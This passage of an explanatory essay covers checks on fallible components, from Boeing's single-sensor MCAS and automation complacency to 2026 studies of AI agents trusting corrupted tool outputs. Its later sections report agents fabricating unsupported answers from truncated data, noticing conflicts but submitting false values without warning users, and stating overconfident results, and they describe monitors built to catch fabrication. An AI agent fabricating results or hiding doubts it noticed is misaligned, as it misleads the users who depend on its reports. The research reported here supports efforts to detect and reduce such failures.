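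The decision rule strongly favoured a check, because the second sensor was already on the aircraft and comparing the two would have taken a fraction of a second. The comparison couldn't have shown which sensor was wrong, but MCAS could have responded safely to a disagreement by leaving the stabiliser alone, since an aircraft rarely needs this software in normal flight. Boeing's redesigned version does this when the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it pushes the nose down only once for each high reading.

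Boeing had relied on the pilots as the check. It assumed in its safety assessment that a crew would recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the stabiliser within seconds, and so rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had made this assumption without accounting for the other alarms that the same bad sensor would set off. The Lion Air crew also had to deal with conflicting speed and altitude readings. There was an alert for disagreement between the sensors, but on most of the fleet it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

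In its final report of September 2020, a US House committee criticised both the reliance on a single sensor and the assumptions about pilots. The design would have been poor even if the sensor rarely failed, because the designers used a slow and uncertain check when the aircraft had one available that took almost no effort.

### Checks that make mistakes

Most real checks, like the pilots, are fallible. Suppose the technician responds to a coolant alarm by taking one reading from the hand thermometer, which is wrong 1 time in 100. If it reads "overheating", the program should shut the machine down. If it reads "normal", the credence in overheating falls to 0.002, but keeping the machine running still has an expected loss of about 200, compared with 100 for a shutdown. The program should therefore shut the machine down either way, so taking the reading wastes time.

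Two readings can be valuable together even though one alone is worthless, so an operator who assessed the thermometers one at a time would reject both. If a second, independent thermometer also reads "normal", the credence in overheating drops to about 2 in 100,000, and the machine can keep running. A program that shuts down at the first "overheating" reading and continues only after two "normal" readings has an expected loss of about 5, including the cost of the checks, compared with 83 without any checks.

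A check has value only if some result would change the decision. With these costs, a single all-clear can justify ignoring an alarm only if the check misses fewer than about 1 overheat in 200. The check's false alarms matter much less, because a needless shutdown costs far less than an ignored overheat. An operator choosing an instrument to verify alarms should therefore look mainly at how often it misses real overheating.

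Errors that the check shares with the original component are even more dangerous. A supervisor who verifies the alarm by looking at the same display will confirm it every time, even when the display is wrong. Any second sensor that fails from the same cause as the first has the same problem.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. It calculates the chance that both miss a hazard as 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, which assumes that their misses are independent. But the same hazards may be hard for both to notice, just as independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the researcher misses 80% of the hardest fifth of hazards and 5% of the rest, and the assistant misses 90% and 15% respectively, their overall rates are unchanged, but the chance that both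 miss a hazard rises to 15%. At worst, the assistant misses every hazard that the researcher misses, and the chance is 20%, the same as for the researcher alone.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher stays as alert as before. If the researcher noticed only a third of hazards because of having an assistant, the pair would miss 20% even with independent errors, the same share the researcher used to miss alone.

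### People who watch reliable machines

Experiments suggest this loss of alertness is real. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

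After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, both groups noticed failures very efficiently. Parasuraman and colleagues interpreted the difference as complacency. It also fits the decision rule to some extent, since watching a system that seems dependable takes attention away from steering. An operator who wants a person to catch rare failures therefore has to consider how much the check would interfere with that person's other work.

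How much a machine does for people matters as well as how reliable it is. Pooled results from 18 experiments show that people generally performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. The average rank correlation between performance and the degree of automation was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. The last figure appears to be based on only two of the six, so its exact size means little.

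If there is time, this favours showing the coolant machine's technician the sensor's reading and letting the technician decide whether to shut the machine down. A technician who only confirms the program's decisions may be much less prepared when the program fails.

Checking finished work may be harder than watching a gauge. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available tests. People readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

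Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users, some of whom described how such habits form. One said they examined a system's work closely at first, then handed tasks over once it seemed to be doing well. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A failure with no visible sign doesn't prompt that caution, so people may keep the confidence they gained on easier cases.

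A person's agreement can also be weak evidence that a machine is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined answers to 122 difficult questions. People who saw a model's top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. If adoption counts as approval, one person's approval multiplies the odds that the model is right by 77/61, or about 1.3, which would raise a credence of 0.5 to only 0.56.

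Telling people to be more suspicious doesn't solve this by itself. In signal detection theory, a checker's ability to separate faulty from sound work is measured by:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) applies this formula to an invented organisation whose staff catch 91.1% of errors with an automatic checker and 50% without it, rejecting 5% of sound work in both cases. Without the checker, their d′ is about 1.6. To catch 90% of errors with the same ability, they would have to reject about 36% of sound work. To catch 90% while still rejecting only 5%, they would need a d′ of 2.9, which takes greater skill or better information.

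Programs that check other programs face a similar trade-off. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), the reviewing models that caught the most planted defects also rejected the most sound changes.

Ordinary operation gives people almost no practice at catching the rarest errors. The coolant sensor reads "normal" during a real overheat about once in 20 million readings, which at one reading a minute is once in 38 years. A technician could miss the only such error in a career without anyone learning whether the monitoring had ever worked. The operator can test the monitoring by planting faults, such as heating the coolant while the display shows a false "normal", and counting how many the technician catches. The faults need to be new to the technician and to resemble the real danger, because a good score on familiar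 test faults may show only that the technician has learned to recognise the tests.

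## How AI agents treat the outputs of their tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call, reads what they return, and then answers or acts. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers made the tools return false outputs with no error signal and recorded whether the agents accepted them.

### How often agents accept a false output

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools. The models used web search to answer 418 factual questions, a sub-agent (a second model that reports on each document) to summarise papers and novels, and a code executor (which runs programs the model writes) to solve 300 arithmetic problems.

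The researchers altered the part of each tool's normal output that mattered for the answer. A search for the German chancellor returned pages naming Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. A summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, a type of neural network, described the network as using convolution instead of attention. The code executor multiplied or divided every number by a factor of up to two, and half the time it also reversed the sign.

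The adoption rate is how often false content returned by a tool appeared in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models for the most plausible kind of corruption.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
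| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models varied widely in how often they adopted false tool outputs, and resistance to one tool's errors didn't carry over to another's. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search results.

Four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did somewhat better on a subset of 90 search questions, with adoption rates of 49 to 59% and override rates of 33 to 40%. The override rates are imprecise because each model answered each question only once. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14 to 55%.

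Agents relied on their tools more when they couldn't see the original material. In one test, a sub-agent read a long text and agents answered a multiple-choice question from the sub-agent's report. Changing one decisive sentence in the report led the agents to the wrong answer 94.7% of the time. When a task required both a retrieved fact and a calculation, corrupting both tools cut average accuracy from over 98% to between 20 and 26%.

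Agents can also defer to a tool that makes mistakes without any tampering. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a trained classifier that predicts a scientific paper's subject from the papers linked to it by citation. The classifier was right on 30 to 71% of papers, depending on how similar the linked papers were. An agent based on the model Qwen2.5-7B gave the classifier's answer 97.6 to 99.2% of the time. The agent could also request a score designed to warn it when the classifier was probably wrong, but in 83% of cases its only call was for the predicted subject.

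A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters agreed with the classifier 97% of the time, compared with about 60% for one with 1.5 billion. However, the instructions told the agents to consult their tools before answering. Mistral and OLMo models agreed with the classifier only 53% and 60% of the time, so almost total deference may be partly peculiar to the Qwen models.

### Which errors get through

Agents catch more errors when the output looks wrong. When Yang and colleagues altered search results to give unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the average adoption rate fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. Agents adopted 56.3% of false calculations with the correct sign, but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

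Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared obvious faults with silent ones. They tested four agents, based on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2,100 runs with planned faults. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. They gave the right result in 45.6% of the runs, asserted a wrong or unsupported result (fabrication) in 17.3%, and reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result (honest failure) in 37.1%.

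Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned only part of the requested data as if it were complete, and 38.3% of these runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure.

In one run, an agent read half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars "across all rows", when the correct total was 48,750. It added the figures correctly, but nothing in the tool's output showed that rows were missing. Kaynar and colleagues call this error silent ingestion, because the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. An agent that receives "permission denied" can hardly make the same mistake, because it has no figures to add up.

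A test of this explanation changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure fixed. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. The difference was much smaller for the weakest agent, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated an answer in 33% of runs even after a refusal.

The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of truncated data. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, truncation changed nothing, for example because the tool had only one row to return. Refused access often left the agent no way to finish the task, and only 6.6% of those runs were correct, compared with 39.5% for truncated data. An operator who counted only correct answers would think truncation was the milder fault.

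### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Some agents accepted false outputs even after noticing a conflict. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict or another problem with the output in 88 to 96% of these runs, and it contained the correct value in 64 to 73%. But across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search results or calculations included a warning to the user, or 1.5% when Muse Glimmer was excluded.

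Many agents also called the tool more often when its outputs were false, which suggests that they had noticed something was wrong. But calling it again couldn't help, just as checking a stuck coolant sensor again can't. The executor applied the same factor every time within a problem, and the researchers altered new search results to support the same false answer.

An agent can express doubt about a tool's output and still give it as much weight. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen agent's answers were more often wrong when it hedged more in its text after the first search. A user who took the hedging as a sign of careful checking would have been mistaken.

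Tools can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured a small Qwen model's stated confidence on questions it answered wrongly both with and without tools. On one set of search questions, its average confidence rose from 0.86 without tools to 0.97 after it was trained to use a search engine. On a set of competition mathematics problems, training it to use a code interpreter lowered its average confidence from 0.97 to 0.87, which is still far too high for wrong answers.

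Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. If so, the code interpreter's advantage depends on its failures producing visible errors. An interpreter that returned wrong numbers without an error message, like the corrupted executor, would give no such warning.

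### How much deference is reasonable

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that an agent over-trusts its tools. The rate covers only cases where the tool returned something false, but in ordinary use most outputs are presumably correct, and the agent doesn't know whether a given output is. A perfect Bayesian reasoner that received only false "normal" readings from the coolant sensor would have an adoption rate of 100%, because after each reading its credence in overheating would be only 5 in 100 million.

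An agent with its own view of the answer has more to go on. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model alone is right with probability a, the tool is right with probability t, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the tool is:

P(tool right | disagreement) = t(1 − a) / [t(1 − a) + a(1 − t)]

| How often the model alone is right | Tool wrong 1 time in 1,000 | Tool wrong 1 time in 100 | Tool wrong 1 time in 10 | Tool wrong half the time |
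|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If the agent has no other evidence, it should side with whichever source is right more often. An agent that is right 90% of the time should accept the output of a tool that is wrong 1 time in 1,000 when the two disagree. If a researcher then corrupted every output, an agent following this sensible policy would accept them all, giving an override rate of 100%.

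The override rate is still the more informative measure. A model that cannot name the chancellor without searching can only accept the search result or decline to answer, so its adoption rate reveals little about its judgment. The override rate covers only questions the model could answer correctly on its own, where its own answer could have exposed the error. A model that weighed the tool's output against its own answer would adopt fewer false outputs on these questions than on the rest. In the experiment, the average for search fell only from 68.0% to 56.4%, and the average for the code executor hardly changed. The four GPT models in the main test solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but they still adopted 49 to 60% of the false results on the problems they could solve.

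Models should also rely more on memory for facts that never change, such as the first animal to orbit the Earth, than for facts that can go out of date, such as who holds an office. All 14 models correctly named Laika without a search, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered results. The override rate was 54% for facts that never change and 56% for facts that change quickly. The difference should have been much larger if the models had accounted for how their memory could be wrong.

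An agent has little excuse for accepting some errors, even if its tool rarely malfunctions. A positive number raised to a power can't be negative, so a negative result from the executor shows that something has gone wrong. An agent over-trusts the tool when it reports such a result anyway, or when it writes down the correct value and then submits the false one without a warning.

Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted 40.2% of false numbers when they came from the executor, but only 1.8% when the same numbers were presented as information from a user. This difference is hard to interpret. Some of it is justified, because executors are better at arithmetic than most people. The models had also been told to use the executor, so they may have accepted some of its numbers because they were following that instruction.

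Deferring to a tool can still be better than not having it. Zhang and colleagues compared agents given correct search results, misleading results or no evidence, with everything else the same. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct results, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 with misleading results. GPT-4o, the stronger model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. Misleading evidence was worse than no evidence for both models.

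These scores give a rough estimate of how common misleading results would have to be before the agent would do better without search. If a share c of questions came with misleading results throughout and the rest with correct ones, the Qwen agent would break even when:

44.8 × (1 − c) + 4.7 × c = 22.3

This gives c = 0.56. The break-even share is lower for GPT-4o, at 0.21, because that model loses less by answering from memory. Both shares are hundreds of times as high as the coolant sensor's malfunction rate. If a tool rarely malfunctions, an agent would do better on average by accepting all its results than by ignoring them. A single bad result also did much less damage than a long run of them. When only the first search was misleading, the Qwen agent still scored 39.1.

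An agent can also disagree with its tool too often. In Wang and Vemuri's comparison, the Mistral and OLMo agents disagreed with the classifier much more often than the Qwen agent, but they were right on only 32% and 36% of the papers, compared with 49% for the classifier. Their disagreements weren't concentrated on the papers where the classifier was wrong.

### Prompts, labels and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its tools can be wrong. Yang and colleagues tried several instructions on six models. In a verification prompt, they told the agent to make one more, substantially different query if an output conflicted with what it already knew. In a comparison prompt, they told it to compare the output with its prior knowledge before answering.

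| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code executor | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |

The comparison prompt reduced adoption more for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct outputs. For search, it prevented about 8 adoptions per 100 false outputs but lost about 3 correct answers per 100 correct outputs. If preventing an adoption and keeping a correct answer matter equally, the prompt is worth using only when more than about 3 in 10 outputs are false. The verification prompt did not measurably reduce accuracy, though an extra query takes time. It might also work better in ordinary use, where a new search could find a page with the right answer.

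Reliability labels had little effect on whether agents adopted search results. When every result carried the label "low" and the agents had instructions to consider it, the average adoption rate fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With the label "high" it was 74.9%. Numerical labels had even less effect, with adoption at 71.5% for a stated reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. If these numbers were the probability that a result was correct, a model that is right about half the time should have accepted most results labelled 0.95 and rejected most of those labelled 0.10. But the labels didn't explain what the numbers meant, and an agent with no answer of its own may have preferred a doubtful result to none.

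An instruction to be honest helps only if the agent has noticed a problem. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% of runs when the system refused access to a file, but it stayed at about 40% for truncated data. Letting the agents reason in writing before acting was more useful, since removing this step raised fabrication with truncated data from 38% to 52%.

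Training models not to over-trust tool outputs has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained three models with several standard methods, including one that rewarded them for preferring answers that did not adopt a false search result. That method lowered the rate at which the models adopted false results by at most about 5 percentage points.

Xuan and colleagues had more success training small models to state appropriate confidence. One reward gave a point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence, so right and wrong answers scored the same when the stated confidence was 0. A model with 3 billion parameters became well calibrated under this reward, but its accuracy on one set of questions fell from 43% to 22%. A revised reward, which always gave more for a right answer than for a wrong one, kept accuracy at about 45% and reduced the average gap between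 confidence and accuracy from 0.53 to 0.30. This was a clear improvement, but users still couldn't rely on the stated confidence.

### Checking answers automatically

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabricated answers. An early version used a language model to judge whether each final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones.

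The judge may still have done better than guessing. Without a monitor, the agents gave about 2.6 correct answers for every fabricated one. If the early version judged a similar mix, it must have been about three times as likely to veto a fabricated answer as a correct one. Correct answers made up a large share of the vetoes because they were so much more common.

The final version of the monitor checks answers mostly with ordinary code. It looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if it finds none of them. It recalculates any total, average or count the task calls for from the rows the agent received. If an answer contains no value to check, the monitor prompts the agent to restate its result. It uses a language model at this stage only to check whether the agent has answered the right question. After a veto, the agent can revise and resubmit its answer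 once, so a mistaken veto doesn't necessarily lose a correct answer. The monitor also reviews the agent's steps after an error appears, using a stronger model than any of the agents, and can suggest what to do next.

With this monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often but gave fewer correct answers, perhaps partly because the recalculation step misread some tasks and rejected correct results.

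The monitor was least effective against truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs planned with this fault, because it acts only after an error and truncation doesn't produce one. Recalculating the total from the same incomplete rows gives the same wrong total.

Detecting a false output is only useful if the agent has something better to use instead. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent results. With a Qwen agent, the filter rejected nearly all the corrupted results when corruption was frequent, but the agent's answers improved only modestly because it then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. The filter worsened the answers of a Llama agent, which scored only 2.9 out of 100 without evidence.

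Sometimes the available information doesn't show when to distrust a tool. Wang and Vemuri estimated how much the Qwen agent would gain if it always chose the best available answer. They then tried to predict the best choice for each paper from the classifier's confidence and simple facts about the paper's neighbours in the citation network. Their best methods achieved only a sixth to a third of the possible gain. Better signals might do more, but an agent with only these would have to accept many of the classifier's mistakes.

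### What an explicit failure model would add

The agents in these experiments had no explicit model of how their tools fail and no variable for whether a tool was working. A language model may have learned something about tool failures from its training, but the usual agent program doesn't require it to calculate how probable an output would be if the tool were broken. The program adds each tool output to the text that the model reads before it continues.

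A failure model would also help an agent choose which test to run. The corrupted executor multiplied every printed number by a fixed factor, so an agent that suspected this could have asked it to print 1. A result of 1.3 would have proved that the executor was faulty and that the factor was 1.3, and the agent could then have corrected its original answer.

An agent that considered truncation possible could ask a database how many rows a table contains and compare that with the number it received. The count comes back as a single row, which truncation couldn't shorten. This check would take one extra call, and the agent could reserve it for important totals.

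The models may already contain some of the information that a status variable needs. Yang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the internal activity of three models just after the executor's first output. Among the outputs that the agent went on to accept, the classifier distinguished false ones from correct ones almost perfectly. It may work only on this kind of corruption, so it could miss faults it hadn't seen in training. Shifting the models' internal activity in the direction associated with false outputs generally reduced adoption but did little to improve accuracy. At the strongest setting, the models also gave more wrong answers when the executor was working properly.

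A separate program could maintain the failure model and leave the language model to interpret text. This is easiest for tools with a few well-understood faults, such as a database or the coolant sensor. A web search can be wrong in so many ways that any list of faults would be incomplete, and pages that copy from each other can repeat the same error. For search, the program might have to settle for using a rough malfunction rate for each type of source and checking a second source that is unlikely to have copied the first.
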